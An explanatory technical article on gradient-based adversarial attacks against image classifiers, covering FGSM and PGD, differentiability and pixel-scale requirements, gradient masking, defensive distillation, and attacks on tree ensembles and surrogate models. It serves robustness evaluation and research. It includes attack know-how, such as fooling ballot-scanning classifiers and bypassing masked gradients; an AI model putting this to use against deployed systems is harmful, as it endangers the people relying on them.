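# Compatibility requirements for gradient-based adversarial attacks: differentiability, input ranges and classifier versus detector tasks

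## What a gradient-based attack needs from a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. In computer vision, the input is usually an image and the change is a small adjustment to its pixel values, often too small for a person to notice. A gradient-based attack finds such changes using the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an image with a given label. The attack computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel and adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Researchers use these attacks mainly to measure robustness, by attacking a set of images and counting how many the model still classifies correctly.

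That count is only as reliable as the attack used to produce it. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) warns that a good score may indicate a robust model or merely a weak implementation of the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how they were applied. Most of this subject concerns one type of such error, in which the attack relies on something the model does not provide.

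### Goals, limits and access

Carlini and colleagues ask every evaluation to state a threat model, meaning its assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The attacker usually wants the model to output a wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only with the one the attacker chose in advance. In some applications, only certain errors matter. Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection, a malicious program that passes as benign is a serious failure, but a benign program flagged as malware may be of no interest.

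The attacker's capability is a limit on the size of the perturbation, stated as a number, epsilon, and a norm, which is a rule for measuring that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. A perturbation of (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) therefore has size 0.1 in ℓ∞, about 0.17 in ℓ2 and 3 in ℓ0, so epsilon sets a limit only when the norm is specified. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but they use them because the limits are precise and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

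An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box access, where they know the whole model and its parameters, to black-box access, where they see only its outputs or nothing at all. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) also describes grey-box settings, where the attacker may know the architecture or the training data but not the parameters. A black-box attacker can still use gradients, either by attacking a differentiable surrogate model or by estimating the target's gradient from repeated queries. FGSM and PGD, the two standard methods below, assume white-box access.

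### The two standard updates

A classifier usually produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Training uses the derivative of this loss with respect to the weights. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the derivative with respect to the pixels, called the input gradient and written $\nabla_x L(x, y)$ for image $x$ and label $y$.

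Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. Close to the original image a smooth loss behaves roughly like a linear function:

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$$

Each pixel contributes its own term $g_i \delta_i$. If no pixel may change by more than epsilon, the best choice is to move every pixel by the full epsilon, upwards where its derivative is positive and downwards where it is negative. That gives

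$$x_{adv} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)),\ x_{min},\ x_{max}\big)$$

where clipping pulls any value outside the valid pixel range back to the nearest end of it. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the target label in place of $y$ and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss on that label.

The method takes little compute and causes many errors in undefended models. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixels between 0 and 1 and an epsilon of 0.25. A simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a maxout network, a deeper model, got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. They explain the effect using a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the step shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs although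 no single input moves by more than epsilon. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01, an epsilon of 0.007 shifts the output by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.03.

This linear explanation may not also account for the weakness of deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, with a different linear function in each region of the input space, and the explanation assumes that an image and its FGSM version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in a direct test, the two images lay in different regions and the FGSM direction tended to cross more region boundaries than a random direction did. FGSM can succeed even if the explanation is wrong. But if the path crosses many regions, the gradient at the starting point is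 out of date well before the step ends, which is a good reason to recompute it along the way.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does exactly that. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as a search for the highest loss within the allowed set, and PGD as the standard tool for such a search:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),\ x_{min},\ x_{max}\big)$$

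Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns the image to the allowed set around the original. For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection limits each pixel's change to at most $\epsilon$. For the ℓ2 norm, it scales the whole perturbation down to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. Clipping to the valid pixel range afterwards cannot undo the projection, because the original pixels are already in that range and clipping can only move a pixel closer to its original value.

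Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point in the allowed set and repeat it from other random points. For several images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses than PGD does, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. The evidence comes from two small datasets and from networks with ordinary or adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues recommend PGD as a starting point for ℓ∞ attacks, but warn that a defence that changes the architecture or training is likely to affect how well PGD works. They reject FGSM alone as a test because some defences resist it almost perfectly but fail against other attacks.

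Anyone implementing these updates from the original papers should watch for errors in the printed formulas. Mądry and colleagues print the gradient at $x$ instead of at the current image $x^t$. If the formula were followed literally, every step would go in the same direction, and PGD started from the original image would end at the FGSM image. Papernot and colleagues print FGSM without the sign function, which would make the step size depend on the size of the gradient as well as on epsilon.

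### An example with three pixels

A linear classifier with weights $w = (2, -1, 3)$ and bias −2.1 assigns the positive class when its score $s = w \cdot x - 2.1$ is above zero. An image with pixels (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) belongs to the positive class, and its score is 1.0 − 0.4 + 1.8 − 2.1 = 0.3, so the classifier labels it correctly.

The cross-entropy loss for this label is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, here about 0.55. The input gradient comes from the chain rule, in two factors:

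$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{dL}{ds} \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \approx -0.43 \cdot w_i$$

The gradient is therefore about (−0.85, 0.43, −1.28), with signs (−, +, −). With an epsilon of 0.1, FGSM gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.5). The new score is 0.8 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 2.1 = −0.3, so the classifier is now wrong.

The score fell by 0.6, which is epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3). No other perturbation within the limit can lower it further. Only two of the eight ways to move each of the three pixels up or down by 0.1 change the classifier's answer. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression in general because the score is linear. They trained a logistic regression model to tell threes from sevens, and FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

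### Four requirements

A real model puts more steps between the pixels and the loss. If the steps are $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_k$, with $f_1$ acting on the pixels and $f_k$ producing the model's output, the chain rule gives the input gradient as a product:

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_k^{\top}\, \nabla_{f_k} L$$

Each $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of step $i$, evaluated at the values that passed through that step. This product and the FGSM and PGD formulas determine what an attack needs from a model.

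Every step must have a derivative, including any processing before the neural network, such as resizing or image compression, and any processing after it. Suppose that the three-pixel classifier returned only its label, 1 or 0, and that the attacker computed the loss from that. The label is constant except at the jump, so its derivative is zero everywhere else, and so is the whole product of derivatives. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM would return the original image, and the evaluator would count this as a success for the model even though (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) still fools it. If a model has parallel branches, their contributions to the gradient are added, so a blocked branch removes only its own contribution.

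The gradient also has to indicate the direction in which the loss rises. Multiplying the weights and bias of the same classifier by 1,000 changes none of its decisions or adversarial examples, but it raises the score of the original image to 300. The factor $dL/ds$ shrinks to about $10^{-130}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so FGSM again returns the image unchanged, even though every step has a derivative. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help an attacker find them.

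The attacker has to know the model's pixel scale, because epsilon, the step size and the clipping limits are all set on that scale. If the three-pixel classifier took pixels from 0 to 255, with its weights divided by 255 to match, an epsilon of 0.1 would lower the score by about 0.002, too little to change the classification. Goodfellow and colleagues use an epsilon of 0.007 for their best-known picture, which they explain is one step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, one step is about 0.004. Without clipping to the valid range, an attack can appear to succeed with a pixel value of −0.05, which no image file can hold.

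Finally, a higher loss must mean that the model is closer to the intended failure. Cross-entropy nearly meets this requirement for classifiers. With $K$ classes, a loss above $\log K$ guarantees a wrong label, because the correct class then has a probability below $1/K$ and some other class must have a higher one. A loss below $\log 2$ guarantees a correct label. Between these two values, the label can be right or wrong. With only two classes, the thresholds are both $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and the loss in the three-pixel example passes this value as it rises from 0.55 to 0.85. Other tasks have no standard loss that is tied so closely to failure. An object detector, for example, returns a list of boxes with classes and scores, so the attacker has to decide which failure to cause before choosing a loss.

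### The requirements as a software interface

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library of attacks and defences that works with most machine-learning frameworks. It wraps each model in an object called an estimator, and its attacks use the model only through the estimator's methods. According to the *art.estimators* documentation, every estimator has a `predict` method. Whether an estimator works with the library's white-box gradient attacks depends on whether it also has a `loss_gradient` method, which returns the derivative of the loss with respect to the input.

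| Component in ART | Method | What it gives an attack |
|---|---|---|
| `BaseEstimator` | `predict` | the model's outputs |
| `LossGradientsMixin` | `loss_gradient` | the input gradient, for FGSM and PGD |
| `ClassGradientsMixin` | `class_gradient` | a separate derivative for each class |
| `DecisionTreeMixin` | `get_trees` | the structure of the trees, with no gradient |

A user of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox can build a `BlackBoxClassifier` from only a prediction function, the input size and the number of classes. The classifier can predict, and its interface lists a method for computing the loss, but it has no `loss_gradient` method. The loss value at a single image is not enough to determine the gradient there.

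Two settings depend on the pixel scale. `clip_values` holds the lowest and highest valid values, and `preprocessing` holds a number to subtract from the input and a number to divide it by. Both are easy to leave at their defaults. The default `clip_values` sets no limits (for the black-box classifier, among others), and the default `preprocessing` leaves the input unchanged. Attacks have defaults too, and AutoAttack, a bundle of several attacks in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion*, has a default epsilon of 0.3. That is nearly a third of the range for pixels between 0 and 1, but less than one grey level for pixels between 0 and 255.

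The interface checks that a gradient method exists, but not that the gradient is useful. Nicolae and colleagues describe a wrapper that replaces the true gradients with estimates from repeated predictions, and say that ART approximates the derivative of a non-differentiable preprocessing defence. In both cases, the attack receives an array of the right shape. ART recommends that models output logits rather than probabilities where possible, to make attacks more efficient.

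Training mode is one of three things that users often confuse with the presence of a gradient. Layers such as dropout, which switches off random units, and batch normalisation, which rescales values using statistics of the current batch, behave differently in training and in use. ART has separate switches for these two layer types, and where `loss_gradient` takes a `training_mode` argument, the default is `False`. The input gradient exists in either mode, but an evaluator normally wants the gradient of the model as people will use it.

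Access to a model's weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for obtaining useful input gradients. An attacker can read every threshold in a decision tree and still have no useful gradient, because the tree's output is flat between thresholds. Conversely, a remote service could return input gradients without revealing any weights. Freezing the weights during training doesn't prevent the attack either, because the attack uses the derivative with respect to the pixels.

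A model's framework only partly determines whether an attack can get a useful gradient. PyTorch and TensorFlow differentiate automatically, but only through operations that have derivatives, and a single rounding step in a PyTorch model is enough to make the product of derivatives zero. Scikit-learn, a library of classical methods, has no automatic differentiation, and ART's base class for scikit-learn models lists a loss but no `loss_gradient`. Yet a logistic regression trained in scikit-learn has an input gradient that can be written in one line, as in the three-pixel example.

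## Why a defined gradient can still be useless

The word "differentiable" covers three properties. A function is mathematically differentiable at a point if it has a derivative there. Software can differentiate the function if it has a derivative rule for every step and an unbroken record of the calculation from the pixels to the loss. The resulting gradient is useful to an attacker only if following it leads to a wrong answer within the allowed perturbation.

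PyTorch can return a defined but wrong gradient even for a simple function. ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its derivative is 1. At x = 0, however, PyTorch returns a derivative of 0 because it uses a slope of 0 for ReLU at zero in both terms.

### Kinks, jumps and broken paths

ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope changes from 0 to 1, and a maximum has none where its two largest inputs are equal. These points do little to hinder attacks, because an image rarely lands exactly on one and the derivative is correct on either side. A ReLU with a negative input passes no gradient back, but the network's other units usually do. The maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked consists largely of maxima, yet FGSM made it misclassify most of the digits.

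A maximum causes more trouble when the attacker wants to minimise it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to find small ℓ∞ perturbations by minimising the largest pixel change directly. The derivative of a maximum involves only the largest entry, so gradient descent shrank one pixel's change while another's grew past it, and the search oscillated between two poor solutions. They solved this by penalising every change above a threshold and lowering the threshold in stages. They also warn against clipping pixel values inside the objective, because a pixel past the limit then has a derivative of zero and gradient descent cannot bring it back.

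Rounding, thresholds and argmax (which returns the position of the largest score) are more serious obstacles. Their output is constant except at jumps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps. PyTorch returns a gradient of zero for rounding, and it disconnects the result of a comparison or an argmax from the gradient calculation.

The path from pixels to loss can also break at a smooth step. PyTorch's `detach` returns the same numbers without the record of how the program computed them, and converting an array to NumPy, a library with no automatic differentiation, has the same effect. PyTorch raises an error if the array is tracking gradients, but the error message suggests calling `detach` first. The program then runs, but the image gets no gradient. If the weights after the break still track gradients, the backward pass finishes without an error and leaves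 the image's gradient empty. Code that fills empty gradients with zeros then hides the fault.

### Rounding the three pixels

Suppose the three-pixel classifier first rounds each pixel to one decimal place. Rounding leaves the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) unchanged, so the score is still 0.3. But each pixel can now move by almost 0.05 in either direction without affecting the score. The input gradient is therefore zero, and FGSM returns the original image. The same perturbation as before, (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), still produces (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), which the classifier scores at −0.3 and misclassifies.

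Rounding doesn't make the classifier more robust at this image. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the class is just over 0.05 both without rounding, because the score falls by six times epsilon, and with it, because (0.44, 0.46, 0.54) rounds to (0.4, 0.5, 0.5).

PGD does no better than FGSM here, because the gradient is zero wherever it starts. At least 9% of random starting points within 0.1 of the image are already misclassified, so PGD with enough restarts would succeed by chance. This stops working on images with thousands of pixels, where random changes mostly cancel. An attacker can recover the correct signs by ignoring the rounding when computing the derivative, which is the idea behind the BPDA method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018).

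### Errors, zeros, wrong directions and noise

An error message is the least harmful of the four possible results of an unusable gradient, because the attack stops before anyone can report a robustness figure. A gradient of exactly zero, as in the rounding example, leaves the image unchanged, and the evaluation counts it as correctly classified under attack.

The gradient can also point in the wrong direction, even for a smooth function. Suppose the three-pixel classifier replaces each pixel value $p$ with $p - 0.01\sin(200\pi p)$, which never changes a pixel by more than 0.01. The slope of this step is $1 - 2\pi\cos(200\pi p)$, or about −5.3 at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The software computes this slope correctly, but the negative slope reverses every sign in the input gradient. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1 then moves to (0.6, 0.3, 0.7), and the score rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The attack makes the classifier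 more confident in the right answer, although (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), which is also within epsilon, still scores −0.3.

At other pixel values, the sign depends on the third decimal. If the values are evenly spread, about 45% of the signs are wrong, so on a large image an FGSM step would have roughly a tenth of its normal effect on a linear score. This gradient is close to noise, the fourth outcome. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a real case in a defence that compresses images before classifying them. Replacing one compression model's gradient with random noise gave comparable results, which suggests that the original gradient did little to guide the attack.

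### Saturated probabilities

An ordinary classifier can produce an exact zero with no rounding step at all. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus its label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With $z_i$ for the logits and $p_i$ for the probabilities, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

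As the model becomes more confident in the correct class $y$, $p_y$ approaches 1, the other probabilities approach 0, and every term in the gradient shrinks. This would not affect FGSM or PGD in exact arithmetic, because they use only the gradient's signs, but in 32-bit arithmetic the terms eventually become zero, each at a different level of confidence.

The correct class's term in the gradient, $p_y - 1$, is the first to round to zero. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) explain in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that 32-bit numbers are far more closely spaced near 0 than near 1. Standard software computes $p_y$ and then subtracts 1, so it loses any difference between the two below about $10^{-7}$. This happens once the correct logit is about 16.6 above the log-sum-exp of the others (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials). With two classes, the log-sum-exp is just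 the other logit. The limit is about 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic and only 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, where a confidence of 99.6% is enough to reach it.

The terms for the other classes stay nonzero at much larger logit gaps, because the software computes them directly as very small numbers. The smallest normal 32-bit floating-point number is about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, which corresponds to a gap of 87. Smaller numbers with fewer accurate digits, down to about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, can extend the limit to a gap of about 104.

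Barron and colleagues give the example of logits (9, −9, −9), where the first class is correct. Standard functions in JAX, another machine-learning framework, return zero for both the loss and its derivative with respect to the first logit. The true derivative is about $-3 \times 10^{-8}$. Their paper is about training, but the formula above shows that an attack using this gradient would still push the wrong logits up and would no longer push the correct one down.

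How much this matters depends on how the score is split between the two logits, which has no effect on the model's answers. If we multiply the weights and bias of the original three-pixel classifier by 100, its score becomes 30. With a standard softmax, the logits (30, 0) and (15, −15) then produce identical probabilities. With (30, 0), the second logit is a constant, so the only term that could reach the pixels has rounded to zero, and FGSM fails. With (15, −15), a term of about $10^{-13}$ remains with the right signs, and FGSM succeeds.

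Saturation also affects undefended models. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, a task so easy that most of the models were almost perfectly accurate and extremely confident. They then ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. For a ResNet-20 (a standard convolutional network) trained on plain bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. For a smaller convolutional network, it was zero for all 500 marked bubbles and none of the blank ones, and for a linear model it was never zero. As such tests are usually read, the ResNet would have looked like the safest choice.

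### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of saturation comes from a defence proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). Papernot and colleagues adapted a method for transferring what one network has learned to another. They trained a first network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature, $T$, then used its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size at the same temperature. To classify new images, they set the temperature back to 1. They expected the second network to be smoother and to react less to small changes in the input.

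The success rate of their attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and the gradients shrank by a factor of as much as $10^{30}$.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the small gradients of distilled networks to the change in temperature after training. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the division is removed. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. Widening the gap between logits by 69 is enough to shrink the softmax gradient by a factor of $10^{30}$, so saturation alone could account for the figure Papernot and colleagues reported.

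Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ again during the attack. With that and two other small changes, it reached the target label on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time. Carlini and Wagner admit that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

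One version of the original attack used the logits directly and still failed, because it gave as much weight to a change in a very unlikely class as to a change in a leading one. FGSM also still failed after the division by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

Their later attacks use the highest other logit minus the target's logit as the loss, and succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. They conclude that distillation adds almost no benefit, which slightly overstates their CIFAR-10 results. For randomly chosen target classes, distillation raised the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation from 0.33 to 0.60. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, 0.60 is still less than three grey levels per value.

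Attacks that don't use gradients confirm that the adversarial examples already existed. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a search that uses only the predicted label and found perturbations of similar size on distilled and ordinary networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a follow-up to the original work, acknowledges that the defence destroyed the gradients attacks rely on and did not reduce the model's error.

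### Losses that ignore the scale of the logits

Dividing by $T$ works if the attacker knows that the logits are too large and by how much. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a loss that needs no such adjustment. They first showed the problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the input gradient was zero and PGD was largely ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions, made PGD much more effective.

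The difference between two logits avoids the softmax, but it still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle cause trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR), one of the losses in AutoAttack, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_y}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

where $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest logit of any incorrect class, and $z_{\text{1st}}$ and $z_{\text{3rd}}$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. If the first class is correct, logits of (9, 4, −1) give −5/10, or −0.5. Logits of (900, 400, −100) also give −0.5, although the gap of 500 would wipe out the cross-entropy gradient completely.

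Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, using a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Changing only the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy by more than five percentage points, from 54.00% to 48.53%. The logit difference gave 49.46%.

DLR needs a third logit, so it doesn't work on a two-class problem such as the ballots, and Mahmood and colleagues had to modify it. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy but first divide the logits by the gap between the two largest. They detach that gap so that the software treats it as a constant. Here, breaking the gradient's path helps the attacker. They report stronger attacks than with DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All these losses address saturation at the output, so they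 would not help against a model that rounds its pixels.

### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't help to find them, can arise unintentionally. It occurred in the ballot classifiers, which had no defence, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports it in one of the many types of classical model it tests.

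Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from how a defence works. They contrast this with models whose training gives them gradients that point the wrong way. They describe three types of obfuscated gradients and found at least one in seven of nine defences accepted at a major conference in 2018.

| Type | Cause | Effect on the gradient |
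|---|---|---|
| Shattered | non-differentiable steps or numerical instability | missing or incorrect |
| Stochastic | random changes to the input or the network | different on every run |
| Vanishing or exploding | very long calculations, such as repeated passes through a network | too small or too large to use |

A saturated softmax has a vanishing gradient in the everyday sense, but it fits the definition of a shattered gradient better because the cause is numerical. Differentiable steps can also produce shattered gradients, if following the gradient doesn't lead to a high loss overall. The sine function in the example above would be such a step if someone used it as a defence.

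### From a failed attack to a robust model

Many claims of robustness rest on an argument that is rarely written out in full:

1. The attack found no adversarial example within epsilon of the image.
2. If there were one, the attack would have found it.
3. Therefore there is none, and the model is robust at this image.

The second premise is false, although the reasoning is valid and anyone can check the first premise by running the attack. In the rounding example, FGSM finds nothing, even though (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) is within the limit and gets the wrong label. Carlini and colleagues say more generally that masking can stop an attack without reducing the number of adversarial perturbations.

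A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack would have been more likely to succeed on a weaker model. FGSM fails on the rounding classifier whatever the classifier's weights are, so the failure gives no information about them. FGSM's success on most other models doesn't change this, because those models have useful gradients.

An evaluator can sometimes make the second premise true by checking every input. Within 0.1 of the example image, the rounding classifier has only 27 different inputs after rounding, so an evaluator could check them all. This is impossible for photographs. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works.

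A defender may accept all this and reply that a masked gradient still has value, because it makes attacks more expensive. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) argues for its defence partly in these terms. One attack without gradient access needed 2,847 queries on average and succeeded 24.3% of the time, which the paper presents as a sign of the extra effort required. (It also claims that its robustness is real and not a result of masking.)

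Making attacks harder can be a benefit, but masking gradients does so for very few attackers. Someone who can only query the model never had its gradients, so masking them makes no difference. An attacker with white-box access can see the cause and work around it, and against defensive distillation the main step was a single division. They also need to do that work only once, however many images they then change. Only an attacker who has the whole model but doesn't know about the defence faces all the extra work, and Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying that case. They assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries, and a rounding step meets neither condition.

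Masking also deprives the defender of the most efficient way to measure the model's weaknesses. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly, usually uses the same gradients to generate those examples.

Even a real reduction in the attacker's success rate may not be enough to protect an election. Mahmood and colleagues consider a two-candidate race with a two-point margin in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. If every ballot carries an adversarial bubble and the scanner misreads only one in ten, the trailing candidate wins by half a point.

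## Models without usable gradients and how they are attacked

Whether FGSM and PGD can attack a model at all depends largely on the kind of model it is.

| Model family | Input gradient |
|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, vision transformers | defined almost everywhere and usually informative |
| Logistic regression, support vector machines | a short formula |
| Decision trees, random forests, boosted trees | zero, except at thresholds, where it doesn't exist |
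| Nearest-neighbour classifiers | zero, except where the vote changes |
| Quantised, binarised and spiking networks | zero, unless a stand-in derivative replaces the true one |
| Networks with k-winners-take-all activations | nonzero, but correct only over very short distances |

A decision tree compares one pixel at a time with a threshold and returns the value stored at the leaf it reaches, so its output is piecewise constant. Random forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, so their output is piecewise constant too. The "gradient" in gradient boosting does not help an attacker, because it is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the model's output, not its input.

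A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the training images closest to the input, and a small change to the input usually leaves the same images closest and the vote unchanged. The distances do change smoothly, so an attacker can replace the vote with weights that fall gradually with distance. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, ran FGSM on a nearest-neighbour classifier, an attack that requires a smooth substitute of this kind.

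They also list support vector machines as non-differentiable, although one computes a smooth score before it picks a class. Their own attack on a linear support vector machine moves the image at right angles to the decision boundary, which is the direction of the score's gradient. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn* treats these models as differentiable. Of its nine classes for specific scikit-learn models, only those for logistic regression and support vector classification have a `loss_gradient` method. The other seven cover trees and ensembles, and the module has no class for nearest neighbours. The bagging class combines copies of any base model, so it lacks the method even for logistic regressions, whose averaged probabilities have a useful gradient.

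### Exact search on trees

A tree ensemble divides the input space into boxes and gives the same answer everywhere within each box. An attacker who can read the thresholds can therefore look for the nearest box with a wrong answer.

Suppose three small trees classify the three-pixel image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), and the class is positive if their outputs sum to more than zero:

| Tree | Output at the image | Output after the change | Change needed |
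|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | pixel 1 falls below 0.45 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | pixel 2 rises above 0.47 |
| 3 | +1 | −3 | pixel 3 falls below 0.52 |

The image scores 3. The gradient is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged. But the class changes if the third tree changes its output, or if the first two both do. Changing the class through pixel 3 alone takes a perturbation of just over 0.08 in any norm that measures size. Doing so through pixels 1 and 2 takes just over 0.07 in ℓ∞ and about 0.086 in ℓ2. The best attack therefore changes pixels 1 and 2 under ℓ∞, and pixel 3 under ℓ2 or ℓ0.

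Listing every combination is impossible for a thousand trees. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, instead write the search as a mixed integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem for which commercial solvers exist. The construction has four parts:

1. Each threshold test gets a variable that is 0 or 1. Constraints keep tests on the same pixel consistent, so that a pixel below 0.3 is also below 0.5.
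2. Each leaf gets a variable, and constraints make exactly one leaf active in each tree, in agreement with the tests on the path to it.
3. The values of the active leaves must add up to a wrong answer.
4. The solver minimises the distance from the original image. The tests place each pixel in an interval, and the cheapest choice within it is the point nearest the original value.

Even finding an input that an ensemble assigns to a given class is provably NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem was still solvable in practice for the ensembles tested, which were trained in the ordinary way.

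The experiment used MNIST images of twos and sixes. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees had a test error of 0.25% and a random forest 0.20%, about the same as a neural network. On 100 images that every model classified correctly, the two tree ensembles needed the smallest perturbations under all four norms tested. The comparison with the neural network is slightly biased against the trees, because the solver found the exact minimum perturbation for the trees, while gradient descent gave only an upper limit for the network. But the search was also exact for linear models, and the trees were less robust than those too.

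Exact search is the only attack in this section that can prove that no adversarial example exists. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that this is the case when the solver reports that the problem has no solution. In the three-tree example, a perturbation with an epsilon of 0.06 can change only the first tree's output, so the solver would prove the classifier robust at this image.

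The proof requires the solver to finish. Kantchelian and colleagues also wrote a faster approximate search that changes one pixel at a time, and used it to generate more than 11 million adversarial examples for training a hardened ensemble. On the hardened model, the exact solver was still running after a day, so they reported the best attack it found in an hour, which again gives only an upper limit. By that measure, the hardened model was much harder to attack by changing a few pixels, but easier to attack under the other three norms.

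### Attacking a surrogate model

If the attacker can't read the model, they can train a differentiable surrogate, attack it with FGSM or PGD, and try the resulting adversarial examples on the target. This works because models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes. In the MNIST experiments of Papernot and colleagues, a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the adversarial examples made for a logistic regression model, and a support vector machine misclassified 91.43%.

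An attacker can train a surrogate without the target's training data by having the target label other data. Papernot and colleagues start with 100 images labeled by the target. They train a surrogate on these, then create a new image from each by moving it a small step along the sign of the surrogate's gradient for its label, the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest. The target labels the new images, and the process repeats. The training set doubles each round, so three rounds take 800 queries and ten would take 102,400. Capping the number of new images at 400 a round after the third reduces the ten-round total to 3,600.

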